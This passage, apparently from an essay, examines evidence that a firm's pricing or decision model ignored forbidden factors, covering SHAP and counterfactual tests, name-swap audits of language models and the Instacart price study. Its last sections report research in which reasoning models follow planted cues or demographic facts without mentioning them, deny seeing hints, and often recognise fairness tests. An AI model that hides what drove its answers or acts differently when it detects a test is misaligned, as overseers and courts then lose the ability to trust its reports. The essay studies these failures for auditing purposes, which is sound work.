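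Suppose an expert uses the shares to decide whether a model responds to past spending near this customer. If the expert's rule has at least a 90% chance of flagging any model that responds, it will be about as likely to flag some models that don't. The expert could do equally well by ignoring the model and flagging 90% of cases at random. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the rule's specificity cannot exceed 1 minus its sensitivity, where sensitivity is its lowest chance of flagging a model that responds and specificity is its lowest chance of clearing one that doesn't.

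That is a statement about worst cases, and a firm's pricing model may not be one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the shares predicted the direction of the change and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

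Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers drew the conclusion that the theorem undermines. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria "had no effect" on patients' overall survival. A retailer that offered its sheet as proof that past spending had no effect would be making the same inference.

The theorem does not cover linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly. It also does not rule out methods that use more knowledge about the model, or running the model many times. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming a known limit on how fast the model's output could change.

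Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what a recipient can learn from an explanation beyond the decision itself. One case was the decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions about the inputs. If the tree may be arbitrarily deep, an explanation from the version of SHAP that breaks correlations does not rule out any way the tree might treat a finite random sample of other people. Explaining any finite number of decisions does not change this. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, the explanation does rule something out. The firm would therefore have to prove that its model was simple before its SHAP values could support any definite conclusion about other customers. Günther and colleagues regard ruling something out as a minimum requirement, so even an explanation that does so may not be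 useful.

### Disagreement among methods

An expert for the other side could run a different attribution method on the same price. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often the results of different methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

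Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. Two were tabular and covered criminal defendants and loan applicants in Germany. They checked whether each pair of methods picked the same leading inputs, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign. On a neural network for the defendant data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, where each word was an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the leading words in the same position.

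For images, agreement between methods depended on which units they scored. SHAP and another method, LIME, agreed closely when they scored large patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and a related method was only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

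Disagreement among the methods does not prove any of them wrong, since they measure different things. A retailer could ask a court to accept such differences, as the Second Circuit was inclined to accept different ways of dividing catalogue costs. That comparison holds for disputes about how to divide credit among permitted inputs, but not for disputes about whether past spending affected the price at all, which is a question of fact that cannot be settled by choosing a convention.

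Shares can also change when the firm retrains its model. *Signal or noise?* reports on neural networks that analyze electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but the correlation between their attributions was only 0.52 on average. Bordt and colleagues found that two models of a diabetes dataset made the same prediction 94% of the time, yet their SHAP values were quite different even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

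*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. No ranking of the inputs can then be true to each model, stay the same across models, and place every input above or below every other, all at once. The delivery firm might rank distance above postcode in March and below it in April, with hardly any change in its prices. This is a bigger problem for a firm that wants one certificate to cover a year of monthly retraining than in a dispute over a single price, where the court needs to know only about the version that set it.

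*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual shares fail even for some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes giving shares to groups of inputs instead. The delivery firm would lose nothing by reporting one share for distance and parking time together, since both are permitted. But a joint share for distance and past spending would hide how much past spending contributed, which is what the court needs to know.

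### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test attribution more directly by building data in which they know the effect of each input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) observes that many earlier tests on tabular data defined the right answer only for a model as a whole, so they cannot be used to check the explanation of a single decision. It proposes starting from known formulas, such as weighted sums, and changing the inputs to calculate each input's correct share in each case.

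*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applied a test of this kind to SHAP and other methods. It trained a neural network on each of three artificial datasets, which had 5,000 records and 20 inputs each. On one measure of quality, SHAP scored 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47. The correct answers came from the formulas that generated the data, and a network can predict well without learning the formula, so these scores do not show how accurately SHAP described the networks. To limit this problem, the test included only cases that the network had classified correctly, but a network can classify a case correctly for reasons that differ from the formula.

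Other critics object that attribution methods credit suppressor variables, which have no relation to the outcome but help a model correct another input. Suppose the firm predicts packing time from the weight of a full crate and the weight of the crate when empty. The empty weight has no bearing on packing time, but the model subtracts it to find the weight of the goods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that credit such variables. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that this leads to false conclusions when the aim is to find an outcome's causes.

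The objection is weaker when a court has to decide what a model used. The model used the empty crate's weight, so giving it a share of the credit is correct. If past spending played the same role, by helping the model correct a noisy record of order size, a ban on using it would still apply. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a method that reduces the credit given to suppressors and that outperformed other methods on a standard benchmark. A scientist looking for real causes might well prefer this method, but a firm that used it to defend a price could remove evidence that its model relied on a banned factor.

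### Finding problems, and simple models

Attribution is more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. If an engineer at the delivery firm ran SHAP before launch and saw large shares for certain postcodes, they would naturally ask where the surcharge came from. Asking could prevent a lawsuit, and would only waste some of the engineer's time if the shares were misleading. Günther and colleagues accept this use despite their negative results, and Bordt and colleagues consider attribution useful when everybody involved wants to find the same faults.

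*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the mathematical properties of Shapley values to give guarantees for fairness audits. It measures whether inputs contribute unequally to the predictions for different groups. This could reveal a pattern that no single customer's sheet would show, such as postcode consistently contributing a larger share for heavy spenders. The firm would then have to explain the pattern by a permitted factor.

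For simple models, the shares can be exact. Lundberg and Lee show this for a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. For example, if a model charges 40 cents per kilometre and customers live 5 km away on average, a customer who lives 10 km away has a distance share of 40 cents × 5, or $2. The version of SHAP that breaks correlations also gives exact shares for models that add up a separate curve for each input. Each share is the customer's charge from that input's curve minus the average charge from the same curve.

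However, attribution is least needed in these cases, where it is most reliable, because the firm could give the court the formula itself. A judge could then see whether past spending appeared in it, without having to interpret an attribution of zero that might only mean the customer's spending was average.

### How attribution compares with a cost study

Courts wanted a seller's costs measured rather than assumed. SHAP partly meets this demand, because it runs the firm's actual model instead of relying on a manager's account of it. But its results also depend on the background data, the treatment of correlations and the size of the sample, and the firm chooses all three. Some tools don't examine the firm's model. *FairLint-DL*, for example, trains its own network, which may behave differently from the one that set the prices.

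Attribution looks strongest on the requirement that the Chicago dairies failed to meet, that the evidence be true of the individual. The firm can produce a separate sheet for every customer, which Borden could not have done for each of its shops. But the share assigned to each input is based on comparing the customer with a group, and it does not necessarily show how that customer's price would have changed if one input had been different.

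The shares also add up to the whole difference in price, but the method guarantees this even when individual shares are wrong, because if one is too low, another is too high. Attribution can explain a difference without justifying it. If the delivery firm charged $8 for 8 extra kilometres, attribution would correctly credit all $8 to distance, but the firm would still need an ordinary cost study to defend any of it.

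Causation is the hardest requirement to meet. The version of SHAP that keeps correlations between inputs can credit an input that played no part in the price. The version that breaks them avoids this error, but it can assign zero to an input that did play a part. Neither can distinguish a legitimate postcode surcharge from one that the model learned from past spending. These limitations matter most for a firm that must prove its price rested "solely" on permitted factors.

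A list of each input's share in a decision is also difficult for an outsider to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who sees only individual decisions and their explanations. Each explanation applies only to a small group of similar people, and when the model uses many inputs, the auditor hardly ever finds enough cases in one group to test its explanation. Researchers have also deliberately produced explanations that named innocent factors for models that used race. A court would therefore want its own expert to have access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an expert with this access should ignore the firm's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

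## Counterfactual tests: changing one factor and comparing the results

An expert with access to the delivery firm's model can rerun a decision with one input changed, without dividing credit among the inputs or choosing a baseline. Suppose a customer who has spent $4,000 with the firm paid $11 for a delivery. The expert changes the $4,000 to $400 and leaves every other input alone. If the new price is $9, the change in past spending made a $2 difference to this customer's price.

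An unchanged price proves less, because the model might set the same price for past spending of $4,000 and $400 but a lower one below $100. For one customer, the expert can settle this with the 10,001 runs described earlier. If the price never changes, the past-spending input had no effect on what this customer paid. However, the expert has to change the record at its source. If another program turns spending into a loyalty tier before the pricing model runs, the expert has to rerun both programs.

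Even a complete test of one customer can miss a factor that the model uses. Suppose the model adds $2 for anyone who either spends heavily or lives in certain postcodes. A heavy spender in one of those postcodes pays the $2 whatever the test puts in the spending record, but a heavy spender elsewhere pays it because of past spending. The firm can truthfully tell the first customer that the price would have been the same whatever they had spent. That is a good answer to a claim for damages, but a weaker one under a law like New Jersey's, which bans prices based even "in part" on personal data.

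The test also misses proxies, including the $2 postcode surcharge, because it holds postcode fixed. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the test passes a model that overcharges people of one race and fails a model that corrects the overcharge. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves race out and prices by colour overcharges people of that race, yet it passes the test because race is not an input. If the insurer includes race, a simple linear model can subtract the preference for red that is unrelated to driving, which removes the overcharge. This model fails the test because changing the driver's race while the car stays red changes the price.

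Lenders face the same conflict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender's loan pricing, found disparities. It concludes that a model that took race and gender into account could reduce them but would be illegal to use.

### Changing a fact and everything it causes

Kusner and colleagues proposed a different comparison, called counterfactual fairness. It changes the forbidden factor together with everything that the factor causes. Write *A* for the forbidden factor, *X* for the other facts about the person and *Ŷ* for the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if

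P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every result *y* and every other possible value *a′*. Both sides describe the same person, whose real characteristics are *x* and *a*. On the right, *A* takes another value and its consequences change with it.

Applying this to past spending runs into a difficulty at once. What people spend on groceries does not determine where they live, so postcode would stay the same and the $2 surcharge would pass. Postcode and spending are correlated because income influences both. Kusner and colleagues advise that the set of protected factors should normally include the causes of anything already in it, so the firm should ask what would happen if the customer's income were different. Here is a simple diagram of the firm's situation, for a model that does not use past spending directly:

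```
income → past spending
income → order size → price
income → postcode → parking time → price
income → postcode → $2 surcharge → price
```

Suppose the model charges $6, plus 25 cents for each minute of parking, $1 for an order above $60 and $2 in the surcharged postcodes. A customer with a high income lives in one of those postcodes, where parking takes 6 minutes, and orders $75 of groceries. The price is $10.50. The test then takes three steps:

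1. Infer what is particular to this customer. The firm believes that an order comes to $50, plus $20 if the household has a high income, plus an amount for the household's own needs. For an order of $75, that amount is $5.
2. Set income to low.
3. Work out the consequences. The household's own needs are still $5, so the order falls to $55. The firm also predicts that the household would live in a postcode with no surcharge, where parking takes 2 minutes.

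The price falls to $6.50, so the decision fails the test by $4. But $1 of that comes from parking and $1 from order size, and the law permits the firm to charge for both.

A path-specific test separates these effects. The firm first marks each route from income to price as permitted or forbidden. It then keeps any factor that isn't on a forbidden route at its real value. Here, those factors are order size and parking time. Postcode changes with income because it is on the forbidden route through the surcharge.

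| Test | What changes | New price | Difference from $10.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input swap | Past spending only | $10.50 | $0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Income and everything it causes | $6.50 | $4 |
| Path-specific | Income and postcode, with order size and parking time held fixed | $8.50 | $2 |

The path-specific test isolates the $2 that the firm can't defend. It works because parking time is a separate input. If the model received only the postcode and learned one combined charge for each district, the firm could not change the surcharge without also changing the charge for parking. A firm that expects to rely on this test should therefore measure parking time and give it to the model directly.

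The test also relies on the firm's labels. If the firm described the $2 as the cost of heavy traffic and marked that route as permitted, the same calculation would find nothing wrong. To show that the label is correct, the firm would need timings and wage records like those the Chicago dairies collected.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

The comparison involves a household that doesn't exist, so the firm has to persuade the court that it has described that household correctly. More data would help with some parts of the description, such as how often low-income households place large orders, but not with others. Suppose half of high-income households and half of low-income households place large orders. Two very different accounts fit these figures:

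- Each household has a fixed need, like the result of a coin toss. Heads means large orders, whatever the household's income.
- Heads means large orders if the household has a high income, and small orders if it has a low one. Tails means the reverse.

Changing a household's income never changes its order if the coin toss ignores income, but always does under the other account. Even assigning incomes at random would not reveal which account is correct, because half of each income group would place large orders under both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing such assumptions as generally unfalsifiable and saying that people should treat the models as provisional.

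"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method by predicting first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 US law students. Its causal diagram assumes that race, sex and a student's unobserved knowledge all affect test scores and grades. When predictions used only the variation that race and sex did not explain, the typical error was 5% to 6% larger than that of a model that used every variable. The predictions of a model that left out race and sex still changed when race changed. These results assume that the causal diagram is right, which is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but a firm that bears the burden of proof would have to defend the diagram against an opposing expert with a different one.

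### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, differ from counterfactual tests. They tell a person what change would have produced a better result. A lender might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been $3,000 higher." This advice is useful, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the EU Court of Justice suggested that something close to it might satisfy the right to an explanation.

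Showing that an applicant would have got a loan with a higher income does not rule out other influences. The same applicant might also have got the loan with the same income and a different postcode. If both are true, a lender that can choose which one to tell the applicant will presumably choose the one about income. A firm that has to show that postcode played no part must change the postcode and report the result.

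### Swapping names and neighbourhoods in language models

Changing a single factor is harder to define for language models, because names and phrasing in the text they read can reveal race or gender. To test these models, researchers have mostly borrowed the paired audit, where investigators send employers identical applications under different names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 models decide whether to call back fictitious candidates for real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured candidates with Black names, by up to 3.01 points. A firm that tested its hiring tool in 2023 and then changed models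 would therefore know little about the direction of any bias in the new one.

These gaps also understate how often the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out because some favoured one group and some the other. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero can conceal strong discrimination in both directions. Some of the differences may have come from the particular names rather than from race, and swapping one White name for another would help to show this. An employer that claimed to decide only on qualifications would have to explain all 3,643 differences, whether they came from race or from the particular names.

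More recent models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. To check whether the method could detect bias, they added artificial bias to the triage rankings. The method measured an added difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. A firm that shows a court a test that found no bias should run the same kind of check, because otherwise nobody knows how large a bias the test would have missed.

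Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could often identify a test. When asked to rank four copies of one profile under different names, the models tied all four every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, though the question didn't suggest that answer. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a concealed preference. But a court would have good reason to prefer a test that resembles the firm's ordinary requests.

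*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from changing the neighbourhood. The researchers took real mortgage applications from districts with large minority populations and made a second version of each with the details of a mostly White district in the same metropolitan area. This gave 8,373 pairs with identical finances. Three of the four small open models tested denied the minority-district versions significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in one group of New York applications, where the denial rate was about 55% for the minority-district versions and 34% for the others. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood composition cut the average gap for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 points to 5.6, but slightly increased it for another model.

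The fourth model, Mistral-7B, treated the two versions almost equally in its decisions but gave the minority-district applicants more reasons for denial. A test that compared only the decisions would have missed the difference in reasons.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these gaps may partly reflect how little information the models had, since the applications contained no credit scores. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) supports this explanation. When researchers stated a mortgage applicant's race, recommended interest rates differed by race in 51% of cases with a short prompt, and generally less often with a fuller one. But more detail doesn't always help. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that realistic context brought out bias in hiring decisions. The firm therefore has to test the prompts it uses in practice.

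### What exactly was swapped

A test can mistake the effect of something else in the text for an effect of race or gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, completed each of 2,484 anonymous résumés in 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But those versions also described the candidate in stereotypically male terms, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". In a separate test with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

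Different signals of the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. Changing the kind of signal altered the answers more than changing the race did. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and White users under others. A firm that tested only names could therefore truthfully report no gap even if its model responded to dialect.

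The pricing experiment in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, by Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the delivery firm's case. They asked Jev, a model that returns scores and choices instead of text, to recommend a starting price for a car buyer. They used 125 names and collected 25,000 responses, half of them with the buyer's race and gender stated. The only racial gap they could distinguish from zero was $12.30, in favour of Black buyers, on a scale from $28,750 to $30,895.

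The same model was less consistent when the irrelevant fact was unrelated to identity. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it a shoplifting case and mentioned the sum of two dice. As the sum rose from 2 to 12, the model's implied average sentence rose from 6.34 to 6.81 months. A firm that claims to rely "solely" on permitted factors is claiming that nothing else in the prompt affects the decision, including facts such as dice rolls that a ban on using race would not cover. To test that claim, the firm would have to vary the time stamp, the order of the options and anything else in the model's input.

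### The Instacart test

Outsiders usually can't rerun a firm's model, so they compare its outputs for different people. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test of Instacart by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers each filled an online basket from one of five Target and Safeway stores, adding the same 18 to 20 items at the same time as other volunteers, and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers discarded incomplete and incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

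Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. The highest price for those items averaged 13% more than the lowest, and in some cases was 23% more. Basket totals varied by about 7%. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone within a group saw the same prices. One Target in Minnesota had seven such groups.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in the experiments. It added that brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to set discounts. The researchers had looked for links between prices and age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences.

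That result is consistent with random assignment but can't confirm it. Suppose one test had 44 shoppers, half of them with high incomes, and basket totals had a standard deviation of $3. The average totals of the richer and poorer shoppers would have to differ by about $1.80 before a standard statistical test would detect a link. The company might also have sorted people by something the survey did not ask about. Seven price groups at one store also look the same whether a computer assigned shoppers at random or by their past purchases. The price gaps established that people paid different prices, but only the company had the records that would explain why.

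Instacart could have supported its explanation by producing the software that assigned shoppers to groups and the log of assignments. An expert could then have changed a shopper's purchase history and checked whether the assigned group changed. Nobody had a legal right to demand this. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company ended the tests on 22 December.

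A regulator who has a table of prices but no access to the model would typically use regression to estimate whether a protected characteristic affects price after accounting for legitimate factors. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that the usual formula gives the wrong margin of error for this estimate. The formula assumes that prices vary partly by chance, but most pricing algorithms always return the same price for the same inputs. The regression's errors come instead from its failure to match the algorithm, and treating them as chance can make the result look more or less certain than it is.

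### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the delivery firm picks 3,000 customers at random, tries every spending figure for each, and never sees a price change. If past spending affects the prices of a fraction *p* of all customers, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The 95% upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Out of a million decisions, up to about 1,000 could still depend on past spending. To lower the bound to one in a million, the firm would need about 3 million clean tests.

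The affected customers could also have something in common. Suppose a million customers live in 1,000 postcodes of equal size, and in just one postcode the model overcharges everyone with a spending record. All 1,000 people there would be affected, and the firm would have about a 5% chance of missing every one of them in its sample. In *Borden*, Clark objected to evidence that was accurate for most shops and wrong for some. The firm could answer a similar objection by taking a separate sample of 3,000 in each postcode where it has enough customers, or by testing all its customers.

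The bound applies only to customers like those in the sample and to the version of the model the firm tested. It also depends on each test catching any problem that exists. If the firm tries only one alternative spending figure for each customer and finds no problem, other figures could still reveal one.

In a dispute over past prices, the firm may not need a sample, because it can rerun all of the million decisions if it has kept its records and the right version of the model. This might be cheap with a conventional pricing model but would cost far more with a large language model. Future customers are harder to cover because they may have combinations of characteristics that no earlier customer had. Only a proof over all possible inputs would cover them.

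### Whether race can change while all else stays the same

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the comparison itself, arguing that no two people are identical except for race. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, and those categories still shape what other facts about a person mean. A particular school or neighbourhood on a résumé may therefore mean something different when the name changes. In this view, an audit that swaps names reduces race to its outward signs. Deciding whether an action is discriminatory also requires a theory of what makes such treatment wrong, and comparing outputs cannot supply one.

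One reply is that audits measure the effect of perceived race. An investigator can't change a candidate's race but can change what the employer believes about it, and many legal claims concern how a decision-maker reacted to that belief. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study causation. They say it matters a great deal whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination, because such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

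Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Path-specific tests include effects that pass through schools or neighbourhoods, which name swaps leave out, but as Phenomenal World (2019) observes, they still begin by switching race from one value to another on a diagram. They may therefore answer Kohler-Hausmann no better than name swaps do.

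The reply about perception works well for the narrow claim that a name changed a model's answer, because the model receives only the signals in the text. It works less well for the general claim that a model ignores race. Tonneau and colleagues got conflicting results from names, dialect and labels, which is roughly what one would expect if Kohler-Hausmann's argument is right.

A court may also question how the tester assigned people to groups. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. Its expert had sent two observers to sit in parked cars and note which passing drivers looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no standard for deciding who did. A firm that chose its own "Black names" for a test could face the same objection, so it has good reason to use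 lists that researchers have checked with members of the public.

Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a weak objection to the simplest test in the delivery example. Past spending is a number in a database, and the firm can change it without changing anything else about the customer. The objection is stronger when the firm tests for proxies, because the firm then has to imagine the same household with a different income.

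### Rerun decisions as evidence

Rerunning a decision with one factor changed satisfies some of the five demands better than any cost study could. The firm measures the factor's effect in the same model that set the price, and the result is true of the individual customer. The test also shows what caused the price, at least for facts that the model receives as separate inputs.

Accounting for the whole difference in price is harder, because effects measured one at a time may not add up. In the earlier example, a distant customer with a bulky order paid $11, $5 more than a nearby customer with a small one. Shortening the distance alone saves $4 and shrinking the order alone saves $3, which adds up to $7 rather than $5.

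A firm can avoid this by changing all the permitted factors together. Suppose one customer pays $12 and another pays $9. The expert gives the $12 customer the $9 customer's distance and order size and changes nothing else. If the price falls to $9, distance and order size account for the full $3. If it falls only to $10, something else accounts for the remaining $1, and the firm has to find out what. As with attribution, the firm would still need cost records to justify the $3.

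An opposing expert can check the result without seeing the model's code if the firm lets the expert submit inputs and read the prices. The Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores, and this kind of access might have helped. Such access would also protect trade secrets better than handing over the model. With a language model, the expert should send the original request several times before changing anything, because some systems give different answers to identical requests. A small grocer that rents its model may not control how long the supplier keeps the version needed for a rerun.

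## The reasons a model states for itself

An expert can rerun a decision only if somebody has kept the model that made it. A firm that uses a language model could instead save the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose the delivery firm asks a language model to set a price, and the saved text reads: "The address is 10 km away and the order falls in the evening rush, so $11 is appropriate." A judge can read this without an expert's help. It resembles a manager's notes on how they set a salary, and it doesn't mention past spending.

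The text helps the firm only if it is faithful, meaning it names what produced the price. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. The text is incomplete if past spending added $2 to the $11, and unsound if the evening rush made no difference. A firm that has to show its price rested "solely" on permitted factors mainly needs to rule out incompleteness, because the missing factor could be the forbidden one.

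Comparing a model's stated reasons with the customer's file can't show whether those reasons drove the decision. The model may correctly state that an address is 10 km away even if distance had little to do with the price. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checked whether models' reasons were consistent with the résumés, but acknowledges that this does not establish whether the reasons reflect the model's internal computation.

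### Tests with an added cue

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue favoured.
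4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The first three steps are an input-swap test, and the last compares the result with the model's own account.

In the best-known early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models cues such as patterns in the position of the right answer. The models followed these cues without mentioning them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The study also used questions that invite stereotyped answers. The explanations often justified such an answer without mentioning the stereotyped feature behind it, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Walk the Talk?* (2025) repeated this task with 30 questions and found that the GPT models' explanations consistently cited people's behaviour and left out their identity, regardless of how much either affected the answer. If a model's explanations never mention race,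 a court can infer nothing from the omission of race in a particular case.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, adding six kinds of cue to questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Young reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking record should not reassure a court.

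Young then tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them, which leaves 3,115 with no acknowledgement. The rate depended on the model and also on how Young measured it:

| Model | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keyword search and a panel of three models |
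|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The keyword search accepted any matching phrase, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Switching methods moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh to first among the 12 models. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, which Young attributes partly to more explicit cues. A firm that quoted a disclosure rate in court would therefore have to defend how it measured that rate.

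How often the reasoning acknowledged a cue also depended on the kind of cue. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, it acknowledged an answer obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

Which text the firm saves may matter even more. Many models produce private reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A firm that kept only the final answers would lose most of the evidence that a forbidden factor played a part. A small grocer that rents its model may be unable to save the full private reasoning, because some suppliers release only a summary of it.

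### Biases that nobody added

A retailer's pricing requests are unlikely to include a professor's opinion. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences in more ordinary material: job applications, loan applications and university admissions. A language model read a small sample of applications and suggested factors that might sway a decision, such as religion or a formal tone. It then wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one of these factors, and seven other models made a decision on each version. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

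Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, a net difference of about 93 approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one, and said good credit outweighed the same debts when it approved the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it sensible and based on a permitted factor.

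All the gender and racial biases the study detected favoured women or minority applicants. A lender that has to prove it ignored race would fail whether the bias favoured minority applicants or disadvantaged them.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models. It raised one race-related fact in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues treat that statement only as a mention, however welcome it might be to a lender, because a model can dismiss a factor in writing and still respond to it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answer.

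The study could find only influences that the first model suggested. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended fact, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggestions for problems like this. The statistical tests were also strict, so the true number of unmentioned influences is probably higher than reported.

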